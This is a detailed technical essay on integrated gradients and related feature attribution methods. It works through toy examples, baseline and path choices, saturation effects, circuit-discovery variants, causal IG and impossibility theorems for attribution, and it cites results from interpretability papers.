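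Integrated gradients (IG) divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$, where the output is $2^{101}$. IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and $x_2$ a share of 1/101, while the Shapley value gives them half each. They call the equal split "naive" and consider the IG split equitable.

The rule reaches well beyond single products. When a function equals its Taylor series around the baseline, it is a sum of such products in the distances $d_i$, and linearity lets us add up the shares. For a given feature, each product in the series counts

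- in full towards the removal effect, if it contains the feature at all
- in full towards the addition effect, but only if it contains no other feature
- in proportion to the feature's exponent towards the IG score
- as one equal share among the features it contains towards the Shapley value.

Terms of third order or higher can push a feature's IG score outside the range between its removal and addition effects. For example, the score of $x_1$ in $x_1x_2 - x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ is $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$, but both effects are zero. Removing $x_1$ changes nothing because the output is zero whenever $x_3 = 1$, and adding $x_1$ alone changes nothing because both terms are zero when $x_2 = 0$.

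Splitting by exponents has a causal justification for small changes. Raising $x_1$ by 1% multiplies $x_1^{100}x_2$ by about 2.7, while raising $x_2$ by 1% adds only 1%. More generally, IG adds up the effects of many tiny interventions. For the function $x_1x_2$, suppose we move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ in ten steps, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 and then $x_2$ by 0.1 at each step. The increases in $x_1$ add a total of 0.45 to the output, and the increases in $x_2$ add 0.55. With smaller steps, both totals approach 1/2, the IG score. Each tiny effect is real, but it occurs at a different setting of the other feature, so no single change to $x_1$ produces the total.

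The shares also depend on how the features are encoded. Suppose a model computes the volume of a box with a square base from its side, 2, and its height, 3. The volume is $2^2 \times 3 = 12$, and IG gives 8 to the side and 4 to the height. If the model receives the area of the base instead of the side, IG gives 6 to the area and 6 to the height, even though the volume is the same and removing either input still takes away 12. Because of affine scale invariance, switching an input between Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't change the scores, but squaring an input can.

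The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^{100}x_2$ agree whenever each feature is 0 or 1, so all their removal, addition and group effects at $(1,1)$ are identical. IG still gives $x_1$ a score of 1/2 for the first function and 100/101 for the second. The scores differ because the functions differ when features take values between 0 and 1. Such values are meaningful for a pixel's brightness, but a yes-or-no column has none.

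### Where Shapley values differ

Shapley values depend only on the function's outputs when each feature is set to either its baseline or its input value, so they are the same for $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Each value is an average of effects that an experimenter could measure by switching features one at a time. With two features, there are two orders in which to switch them, so the Shapley value is the midpoint of the addition and removal effects. For quadratic functions with any number of features, Shapley values equal IG scores because both methods split each cross term equally between its two features.

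IG and the Shapley value can differ when a function has higher powers or kinks. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, which limits the output, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally because the output needs both features. Someone looking for the limiting feature may prefer the IG answer. Removing either feature changes the output by 1, but neither method can assign 1 to both and still satisfy completeness, because the attributions would sum to 2 while the total change in output is 1.

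IG takes far less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100-by-100-pixel image has $10{,}000!$ possible orders, and that even one sampled order requires running the network 10,000 times. Their concern about unfamiliar images also applies to mixtures of image and baseline pixels.

### Agreement on every subset

Single removals are only one test of a score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define a stricter family of tests called sensitivity-$n$. A method passes for a given $n$ if, for every subset $S$ of $n$ features,

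$$\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{score}_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } S \text{ removed})$$

For $n = 1$, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature. Occlusion-1 always satisfies this condition because it measures each removal directly. When $n$ is the total number of features, the condition is completeness, which IG always satisfies.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study pass the test for every $n$ only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. They argue that in a nonlinear model, the effect of removing some pair of features together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so one number per feature cannot satisfy the tests for both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$.

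For IG alone, the exact limit is additive functions, a slightly wider class than linear ones. For example, IG passes every test on $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which is additive but not linear. Another method in their comparison, which multiplies the gradient at the input by the feature's value, fails on this function because it scores each feature at twice its removal effect. To see why IG's limit is additive functions, suppose the scores match the removal effect of every subset. Subtracting the equation for removing everything except feature $i$ from the equation for removing everything gives $\mathrm{score}_i = A_i$, which depends only on feature $i$'s own value. By completeness, $F$ then equals its baseline value plus a sum of single-feature functions. If this holds at every input, $F$ is additive.

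Real networks fail the exact test, so Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the two sides correlate, though even a high correlation would not have shown calibration. They drew 100 random subsets of each size, from one feature to about 80% of them, and averaged over 1,000 samples per dataset. The correlation for Occlusion-1 fell steadily as the subsets grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend IG and similar methods for capturing the effects of features acting together. In a shallow classifier of film reviews, which was nearly linear, every method did almost perfectly. In Inception V3, a much larger image network, all the gradient-based methods predicted signs poorly.

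### Does redundancy favour IG?

Defenders of IG can object that single removals are a bad standard because they miss overdetermined causes, like the two rocks that hit the bottle together. In $\min(1, x_1 + \dots + x_{10})$ with every feature at 1, removing any one feature has no effect, although removing all ten would take the output from 1 to 0. IG gives each feature a score of 0.1, and completeness ensures that its scores are never all zero when the output differs from its baseline value.

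The situation is probably not rare. Mueller argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, since many neurons in a layer act at once and some are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can also prune trained models, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without much loss in performance.

Ancona and colleagues found a case that fits this argument in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and Occlusion-1 did not. They then deleted pixels one at a time in the order each method ranked them, highest first. Following the Occlusion-1 ranking lowered the output more at first, but after about 20 deletions, following the IG ranking lowered it more. Their explanation is that no single pixel in the centre matters much, but deleting several together lowers the output.

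This is a sound argument against relying on single removals, but it doesn't show that an IG score measures the effect of any intervention. In $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, a score of 1/2 is neither the effect of removing the feature, which is 0, nor the effect of adding it, which is 1. The two scores sum to the effect of removing both features, but only because there are no others. In $\min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$ at $(1,1,1)$, each feature scores 1/3, so the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum to 2/3, but removing both doesn't change the output.

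IG does not always share credit between redundant features. For $\min(1, \max(x_1, x_2))$ at $(1,3)$, either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so the two are fully redundant and both removal effects are zero. IG gives $x_2$ the full score of 1 and $x_1$ zero, because $x_2$ is larger all along the line from the baseline. A backup unit that is silent at both the baseline and the current input also scores zero, however well it would take over, because its activation does not change between them.

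Removing pairs of features as well as single ones is a more direct way to detect redundancy. In $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, only removing both features lowers the output, which shows that they are substitutes, whereas their IG scores are the same as in $x_1x_2$. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous.

### The Apollo Research defence

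Apollo Research's post *Interpretability* instead defends IG as a decent attribution method on geometric grounds. The coordinates of a hidden layer are arbitrary, so the post argues that attributions should be consistent under coordinate transformations. If the axes are rotated so that the whole activation lies along one of them, that axis should get the full score and the others nothing. Removal effects depend on the choice of axes. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ they are 1 and 1, but after a rotation that puts the activation on one axis they are 1 and 0. The IG scores sum to 1 in both cases.

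The post also claims that IG is the only method that satisfies both this requirement and four standard axioms. The proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem, which has the gap described earlier, and it keeps the path from the old coordinates after the rotation. If we recompute the Shapley values in the new coordinates, only one coordinate differs from the baseline, so it receives the entire attribution. Shapley values therefore meet the stated requirement too.

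A commenter on the post doubted that anyone needs completeness. The reply was that attributions have to be bounded in some way. But completeness doesn't bound individual scores, as the earlier example with scores of 100 and −99 showed.

In Apollo's *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues wanted to map which features in one layer strongly affect which features in the next, and to find modules in the resulting graph. They averaged IG scores over a dataset by root mean square, then tested the graph by deleting connections, weakest first, for as long as the model kept its accuracy. They note that this test relies on a connection's size being a good proxy for its importance. The scores therefore need to rank connections usefully, but they don't need to be calibrated. The graphs helped them interpret a model trained on modular addition, but the overall method brought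 no substantial improvement on language models.

Apollo Research reports finding no case where, with a well-chosen basis, a feature obviously matters but its averaged score is zero. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ comes close. If $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$ on every sample in the dataset, the IG score of $x_2$ is zero on every sample and so is its average, yet setting $x_2$ to zero always makes the output zero. One could defend the score because $x_2$ never limits the output on real data and never comes near zero. That is a reasonable notion of importance, but it differs from the effect of removing $x_2$.

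Two of the researchers behind that project later turned to interventions. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write that attribution methods are "often poor approximations of ground-truth causal importance". Their method splits a network's weights into small pieces, gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each input, and multiplies the piece by a random number between $g$ and 1. Training pushes every $g$ towards zero while keeping the output unchanged under these random reductions.

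This definition, when applied to features instead of weights, distinguishes the two functions that IG scores alike. In $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, reducing either feature changes the output, so both importances must be 1. In $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the importances only have to sum to at least 1.

Random reductions can miss the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the most damaging reductions and train the pieces to withstand them. They want every subset containing the important pieces to reproduce the output. They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The importances still don't measure effect size. An importance of 1 means that a piece cannot shrink without changing the output, but the change could be small or large.

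## How the baseline and the path change a score

Every worked score so far used a baseline of zero and a straight line to the input. Changing either one can change the scores. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 whether the baseline is $(0,0)$ or $(1,0)$, but the scores differ. The baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, $x_1$ stays at 1, so it scores 0. The slope in $x_2$ is 1 all along the line, so $x_2$ scores 1.

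The path matters just as much. Suppose we start from $(0,0)$ again but raise $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$. While $x_1$ rises, the output's slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 0$, so $x_1$ scores 0. While $x_2$ rises, the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 1$, so $x_2$ scores 1. Reversing the order swaps the scores. On an axis-by-axis path like this, the score of the feature that moves first is its addition effect, and the score of the feature that moves last is its removal effect. If we draw the path with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the curve, which can be anything from 0 to 1 for a path that never backtracks.

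IG scores therefore explain why the model gave this output rather than its output at a baseline the analyst chooses. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the scores divide the rise in output when both features switch on together. With $(1,0)$, they show how much $x_2$ adds once $x_1$ is on.

For additive functions, a feature's score depends on the baseline but not on the path. If a feature enters the output as $x_i$ itself and its value is 5, it scores 5 against a baseline of 0 and −1 against a baseline of 6.

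### What counts as absence

If a black image is used as the baseline to represent absence, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so IG gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale. Sturmfels and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed this for an image network and pointed out that any single-colour baseline has the same problem with its own colour. In their medical example, a patient's blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero if the baseline is also zero, although such a reading would be fatal.

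They tried several replacements, each with its own drawback:

- The valid image farthest from the input has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy removes detail and keeps broad shapes and colours. A pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes, so the scores favour edges and texture.
- Random noise has no such preference, but some noise pixels land near the true values by chance and hide those pixels. Averaging the scores over many noise images reduces the problem.
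- Real training images can also serve as baselines, again with averaging. Researchers call this expected gradients. Absence then means not knowing which image the network received, and the scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. The average takes more samples to settle than a single baseline does.

Averaging scores over baselines drawn from the data can give a different score from using the data's mean as the baseline. Suppose the output is $x^2$ and the feature is −1 in half the data and 1 in the other half. For an input of 1, the mean baseline is 0 and the score is 1. Averaging over the data gives a score of 0, because the output is 1 at the input and at both baselines. The mean can also be a value that never occurs in the data, such as 0.3 in a yes-or-no column.

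To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images by score and replaced the top ones with either the mean or a blurred copy. The correct class's logit fell faster when the baseline was training images or uniform noise than with most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement was also blurred, which suggests that a test can favour a baseline that resembles the replacement. When they instead covered a box around the centre of the scores, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best baseline.

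They also warned against choosing a baseline by how convincing its attributions look. They altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct answer, and the trained network relied on that corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector produced a convincing image of the digit even though it ignores the network.

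Later image results also favour blur. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared ten attribution methods with a test that adds pixels in order of score, deletes them in the same order, and takes the difference between the model's average confidence in the two cases. On ImageNet photographs with an Inception network, ordinary IG from a black image reached 0.19, while a method that starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it reached 0.35. The second method changes both the baseline and the path, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

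For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero word vectors, which correspond to no word. A common alternative is the padding token, a vocabulary entry that fills the unused positions when software processes short and long sentences together. But the software normally masks padding so that it doesn't affect the model's output. A sentence of unmasked padding may therefore be as unlike the model's training data as zeros are.

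A matched prompt is usually a better baseline when the question is narrow. Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measure the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Absence here means the noun has the other grammatical number. The scores can show which parts of the model carry number, but the word "The" scores zero at the input because it is the same in both prompts. The prompts must also line up token by token, which rules out many natural comparisons. Each sample also has a different baseline, which affects comparisons between their scores.

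### Zero or mean for SAE latents

Most SAE latents are zero on any given token, so zero is a natural baseline for them. For a latent that is rarely active, using its mean as the baseline gives almost the same score. Suppose a latent has strength 4 on 1% of tokens and is zero elsewhere, and each unit of strength always adds 0.1 to the output. When the latent is active, its score is 0.4 with a baseline of zero and 0.396 with a baseline of 0.04, its mean.

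The zero and mean baselines give very different scores for latents that are nearly always on. If a latent averages 10 and has strength 9 on this token, then with the same slope of 0.1 it scores 0.9 against zero and −0.1 against the mean. The score against zero includes the contribution the latent typically makes on any token, while the score against the mean reflects only that the latent is weaker here than usual. The mean is probably the better baseline for finding what is special about this input, and zero for finding whether the model uses the latent at all.

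Another problem with setting every latent to its mean is that no real token produces the resulting pattern. A real token activates few latents, but the vector of means has a small positive value for every latent that is ever active.

Marks and colleagues use three kinds of reference value in one project. They score latents against their values on the other prompt when prompts come in pairs, and against zero when they have only single inputs. To test a circuit for subject–verb agreement, they set everything outside the circuit to its mean at each token position, which preserves information common to the task and removes what is specific to the sentence. A latent can therefore have a large score for a pair of prompts but make little difference to the test if its value on the test sentence is near the mean.

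### Points between the baseline and the input

IG evaluates the network at points between the baseline and the input, which the user does not choose individually. If the baseline is a black image and the input is a photograph, these points are darker versions of the photograph, which are fairly realistic. If both are photographs, the points are double exposures. If they are the vectors for "teacher" and "teachers", the points usually don't correspond to any word.

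Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the usual objection to deletion tests, that the altered images are unlike the training data, also applies to IG's interpolated images. A network's gradients at these images are real properties of the function, but training has done little to constrain them.

One remedy is to keep the path near realistic images. Two of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested do this by interpolating inside a generative model, a network trained to produce images like the real ones. They tried three datasets with three networks each, and neither method beat ordinary IG by more than about 0.01 in any of the nine combinations. The generative model may have been poor, but the result suggests that unrealistic points are not the main reason IG does poorly on this test.

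### Gradients from saturated stretches

IG is supposed to fix saturation by averaging over the part of the path where the output is still rising. The average also includes the flat part, though, and the flat part can dominate the scores. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the signed sum. Consider

$$F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 8\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)(x_1 - x_2)$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The second term is zero everywhere on the line, since $x_1 = x_2$ there, so the output climbs to 1 by the halfway point and stays at 1. The first half gives each feature a score of 1/2. In the second half, the slopes are equal and opposite, and they add 2 to the score of $x_1$ and −2 to the score of $x_2$. The final scores are 2.5 and −1.5. Removing either feature changes nothing, and adding either one alone raises the output by 1.

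Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, looked for this effect in three image networks, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split each path at the first point where the correct class's logit had made 90% of its total rise, and computed scores separately for each part. The scores from the second part sum to only 10% of the rise, but their absolute values are larger than those from the first part in all three networks.

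| Network | Part of the path before the cut | Sum of absolute late scores ÷ sum of absolute early scores | Similarity of late scores to full IG | Similarity of early scores to full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.8 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The similarity is the cosine between the two lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. In Inception-v3, the late scores still had the larger total when the cut was at 99% of the rise. The late gradients are smaller than those during the rise, but the late stretch is long, so they add up.

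Miglani and colleagues propose keeping only the early part of the path. They deleted pixels from the top and from the bottom of each ranking and measured the area between the two output curves, which is larger when the ranking is better. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the early scores, 0.249 with full IG and 0.157 with the late scores. The early scores also changed less under small perturbations of the image. Both advantages held in all three networks, although the gain over full IG was modest.

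Dropping the late part of the path leaves scores that are exactly the IG scores of the image at the cutoff. For Inception-v3, that image is on average 28% of the way from the baseline to the original. The network gives it nearly the same logit as the original but may compute that logit differently, so the scores may not explain the output on the original.

Saturation also depends on the output metric. A softmax converts logits into probabilities, and the slope of the correct class's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. This slope is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so scoring the probability instead of the logit shrinks the gradients late in the path when the network becomes very confident. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the total.

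### What other paths change

Many newer methods keep the endpoints but change the path between them. Guided IG, for example, moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where gradients are erratic. Completeness still holds because it depends only on the endpoints, so these methods divide the same total differently among the features.

Kim and colleagues propose Spectral IG, which adds coarse structure before fine detail. It treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a grid of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. It adds the strongest patterns first. A setting controls how much these additions overlap, and at its maximum the method adds all the patterns at the same time, which is ordinary IG.

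Spectral IG performed best in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet with the Inception network, it scored 0.38, compared with 0.30 for Guided IG and 0.19 for ordinary IG. It took about 16% longer than ordinary IG. In a small trial on text, it came close to ordinary IG's performance only when the overlap was large, probably because the strongest patterns in a grid of word vectors may not correspond to anything like an outline.

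Kim and colleagues caution that the scores are not guaranteed to be faithful to the model. Their main test uses only how the scores rank the pixels, so it doesn't measure whether the sizes of the scores are calibrated. What those sizes mean also depends on the order in which patterns enter. Early patterns are added to an almost empty image, so their scores are closer to the effect of adding them, while the scores of late patterns are closer to the effect of removing them.

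### Three computations called integrated gradients

Inside a language model, researchers must also choose what to vary along the path. They use the name "integrated gradients" for three different computations.

The simplest path moves one component from its baseline activation to its current one and keeps everything that doesn't depend on that component at its current value. By completeness, the exact integral equals the component's activation patching effect. If the component is a vector, the scores of its coordinates sum to that effect. These scores are calibrated by construction, but approximating the integral with ten steps requires ten runs of the model with gradients, while patching the component directly takes a single run.

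The next option moves all the latents of a layer together, as in the formula for latent scores given earlier. One set of runs is then enough to score the whole layer, but each latent's score includes only a share of the effect of its interactions with the others.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead interpolates the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and scores edges, the connections between internal components. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the embeddings of the prompt and the baseline prompt, and let $a_u$ and $a'_u$ be the activations of component $u$ on them. The score of the edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ is

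$$(a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v F\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)$$

where $\nabla_v F$ is the gradient of the output metric with respect to the input of $v$. The same $m$ runs score every edge in the model, which makes the method cheap. However, the internal activations follow a curved route as the embeddings move, and the formula multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the endpoints. The result need not satisfy completeness.

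A toy network shows how far the three can differ. It has a single embedding $e$, two internal units that both equal $e^2$, and an output equal to the product of the two units. When $e$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1.

| What moves | Score of each unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| One unit alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both units together, in a straight line | 1/2 | 1 |
| The input embedding (EAP-IG) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

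The slope in one unit is the value of the other. That value is 1 throughout when only one unit moves, and it averages 1/2 when both move in a straight line. With EAP-IG it is $\alpha^2$, which averages 1/3. (Conductance, which follows each unit's curved route, gives 1/2 to each and keeps the sum at 1.)

It takes some care to tell which computation Marks and colleagues use. In the notation used earlier, their printed estimate of the effect of replacing an activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from the other prompt is

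$$(a' - a)\cdot\sum_{k=0}^{9}\nabla G\big(a' + \tfrac{k}{10}(a - a')\big)$$

where $G$ is the output metric as a function of that activation. As printed, only one component moves. But they add that components which don't depend on each other can run in parallel, and that the extra cost grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. If each latent moved alone, the cost would also grow with the number of latents, of which there are tens of thousands per layer. So they most likely move all the latents of a layer together.

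The printed formula also omits the division by ten, so with a constant slope of 2 and a change in activation of 3, it gives 60 when the true effect is 6. The experiments presumably did include the division, since the paper reports that this estimate tracks exact patching effects better than a single gradient does. Anyone who reuses the sizes of the scores should check both points in the released code. The sign of a score depends on two choices in the paper. The clean output is subtracted from the patched one, and with "The teacher" as the clean prompt, the metric rises when the model leans towards the wrong verb, "are". A latent that helps the model choose "is" therefore gets a positive score. For the edges of its circuits, the paper uses a single gradient instead of an average.

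### Causal integrated gradients

All these versions treat the inputs as if each could change without affecting the others. Suppose the earlier model that predicts lung disease from stained fingers also takes smoking as an input. Smoking stains fingers, so an analyst may want to credit smoking with part of the score for the stains.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, do this with a causal graph, a diagram of which inputs influence which. A second model, the surrogate, learns to predict each input from its direct causes. As an input moves along the path, the method splits its movement into a part that the causes predict and a remainder. The input keeps the credit for the remainder (its direct effect), and each cause collects the credit for the movement it predicts (its indirect effect):

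$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial \gamma_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha + \sum_{j}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial \gamma_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the value of input $i$ along the path, $\partial\gamma_i/\partial\alpha$ is the remainder's rate of change, and the sum runs over the inputs that $i$ directly causes. Suppose the predicted risk is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is smoking and $x_2$ is stains. The baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$. Ordinary IG gives each input a score of 1. If the surrogate predicts $x_2 = 0.5x_1$, half of the change in $x_2$ is attributed to smoking, so the causal scores are 1.5 for smoking and 0.5 for stains.

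Michiels and colleagues describe this as routing the path along the causal graph. But the method still evaluates the network at the same points on the straight line, and uses the graph only to divide the credit among the inputs. It therefore has the same problems with saturation and unrealistic points. It also violates the dummy axiom by design. If the model used only the stains, smoking would still get a score of 0.5, although changing the smoking entry alone would not affect the output.

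The first benchmark used artificial data with 100 to 1,000 inputs and a known causal graph. It compared each method's scores with the expected change in the prediction when one input changes and the inputs it causes respond. For inputs with no causes of their own, causal IG ranked these effects almost perfectly, and ordinary IG did far worse. Because the model was linear, ordinary IG's scores exactly equalled the effects of removing inputs, so they were perfectly calibrated for removal even though they poorly reflected the effects the benchmark measured. Causal Shapley values, an older method that also uses the graph, came close to causal IG but took hours instead of minutes.

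With the same number of gradient evaluations, averaging over ten baselines did worse than using the single zero baseline, because each path had only ten steps instead of 100.

The second test used simulated cells with more than 2,300 genes each. The model predicted how far a cell had developed, and the test measured how well the attribution scores picked out the regulator genes that drive development. On a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100, causal IG got 97.8 with the correct graph.

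The result depends on the graph, especially on the direction of its arrows. When Michiels and colleagues reversed a quarter of the links among the driving genes, the score fell to 78.6, and when they reversed three quarters, it fell to 50.7. Removing links lowered the score less, to 93.3 with a quarter removed and 70.4 with three quarters removed. Adding false links did little harm, probably because the surrogate learns not to use them.

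The true graph is unknown for real blood cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, so Michiels and colleagues built one from a curated database and deleted 399 of its 12,136 links to remove loops. Causal IG ranked regulators that respond to interferon higher than ordinary IG did, though the list of those regulators came from another inference method, not from experiments on each gene. Ordinary IG was much better at finding genes whose activity had changed. These genes made up 94–100% of its top ten in each cell type, compared with 34–52% for causal IG. The two results are compatible because regulators often change little themselves.

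Michiels and colleagues say the method is meant for finding causes in the data, not for debugging a model. Even when used to find causes, it can give wrong results if the graph omits a common cause. If an unmeasured gene drives two measured ones, the method includes that gene's influence in their direct effects, and a better surrogate cannot correct this.

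## What the impossibility theorems rule out

The earlier examples showed that IG scores can mislead on particular functions, but each failure could be blamed on the choice of function, baseline or path. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (PNAS, 2024). If an analyst knows only that a model belongs to a rich class of functions, then for certain questions about the model's behaviour, no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem applies to both IG and Shapley values, which are complete and linear.

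### Two functions with the same score

The idea already works with one feature. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare

$$f_0(x) = x, \qquad f_1(x) = \min(3x,\ 4 - 3x)$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the score is 1 in each case. But near the input, $f_0$ has slope 1 and $f_1$ has slope −3. Raising $x$ to 1.2 increases $f_0$ to 1.2 and reduces $f_1$ to 0.4.

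Scores for other features don't help to distinguish $f_0$ from $f_1$. If the output is $f(x_1) + h(x_2, \dots, x_n)$, the IG score of $x_1$ is $f(x_1) - f(x'_1)$, and the other scores depend only on $h$. Replacing $f_0$ with $f_1$ therefore leaves every score unchanged.

The argument needs three conditions:

- The method is complete, and it is linear in a slightly strong sense: when the output is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
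- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about. If the baseline is a distribution of reference inputs, some of it must lie outside.
- The model class contains piecewise linear functions with enough pieces to combine the behaviour of interest near the input with a freely chosen value elsewhere. The function $f_1$ has two pieces, and large ReLU networks can represent far more complicated ones.

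The first condition is stronger than the linearity axiom described earlier. With two features, for example, a method could score the first by its slope at the input and give the second the rest of the total. This method is complete and satisfies linearity, yet it reveals the first feature's slope exactly. IG and Shapley values also satisfy the dummy axiom, which excludes such methods.

### The hypothesis test

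Suppose the analyst has to choose between two hypotheses, say $H_0$, that the output falls when the feature rises slightly from its input value, and $H_1$, that it rises. A test $h$ takes the list of scores $\phi(F)$ and returns the probability of answering $H_1$. It can make two kinds of error, and the theorem uses the worst case of each:

$$\text{false alarm} = \sup_{F \in H_0} h(\phi(F)), \qquad \text{miss} = \sup_{F \in H_1} \big[1 - h(\phi(F))\big]$$

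Under the three conditions, the false alarm rate and miss rate of every test sum to at least 1. Someone who ignores the scores and answers $H_1$ with probability $p$ already gets a sum of 1, with a false alarm rate of $p$ and a miss rate of $1 - p$.

The proof uses two functions, one from each hypothesis, that have the same scores $v$. The test returns $H_1$ with probability $h(v)$ on both, so its false alarm rate is at least $h(v)$ and its miss rate is at least $1 - h(v)$. Most of the proof consists of constructing these functions by giving them different behaviours near the input and then adjusting them elsewhere until their scores match.

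### Recourse, spurious features and repeated queries

Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to three tasks. The first is to describe how the model behaves near the input. The second is to detect spurious features, which the prediction should not depend on, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The third is recourse, which means determining whether a change within someone's reach would improve the output, such as whether more savings would improve a rejected loan applicant's result.

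The paper settles the first task by proof and adds experiments on the other two. It reports the experimental results as ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold on the score varies. Random guessing gives the diagonal. The paper doesn't report the areas under these curves, so the experiments give no single figure for how much worse one method is than another.

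"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proposes defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly, and reports that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. For the loan applicant, an analyst can try several attainable levels of savings and see whether the output improves. If it improves over a tenth of the attainable range, 30 random values will all miss that part with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If it improves over only a thousandth of the range, the probability is about 97%. So querying also needs an assumption about how much of the range improves the output, but more queries reduce the error, whereas computing an IG score more precisely does not.

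Thirty runs is also typical for IG, but one set of IG runs scores every feature. Answering the recourse question separately for each of 10,000 pixels would take 300,000 runs.

IG also queries the model along its path, and the results can contain the answer even when the final score does not. For $f_1$, the gradient at the last step is −3, so the output falls as the feature rises from its input value. The final score doesn't show this because IG averages that gradient with the others.

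### From a class of models to one trained network

The theorem's error rates are worst cases over the whole class, so a test could fail by this standard and still be right about most networks that training produces. Suppose the output rises with a feature near the input in 90% of the trained networks that give the feature a score of 1. Answering "rises" is then correct for 90% of those networks, even though a single function like $f_1$ makes the worst-case false alarm rate 1. The proof does not establish how often training produces such functions.

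An analyst who knows that the slope changes slowly can rule them out. If the slope in feature $i$ changes at a rate of at most $K$ per unit of $\alpha$ along the path, its average is within $K/2$ of its value at the input:

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| \le \frac{K}{2}$$

If the score is 1, the distance is 1 and $K = 0.5$, the slope at the input must lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so the output rises there. No finite $K$ works for $f_1$ because its slope jumps from 3 to −3.

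*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves a related result for other methods. If the model is smooth enough, any complete, linear and sensitive attribution equals the gradient times the input plus a remainder that is zero for linear models. The paper also cites evidence that IG behaves much like gradient times input in deep ReLU networks. Where that is true, IG scores do carry information about the slope at the input.

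There is some direct evidence that attribution scores can carry information about trained networks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that attribution over SAE latents recovered an inserted sentiment signal well above chance. However, most of the measured associations between scores and causal effects were not significant after statistical correction.

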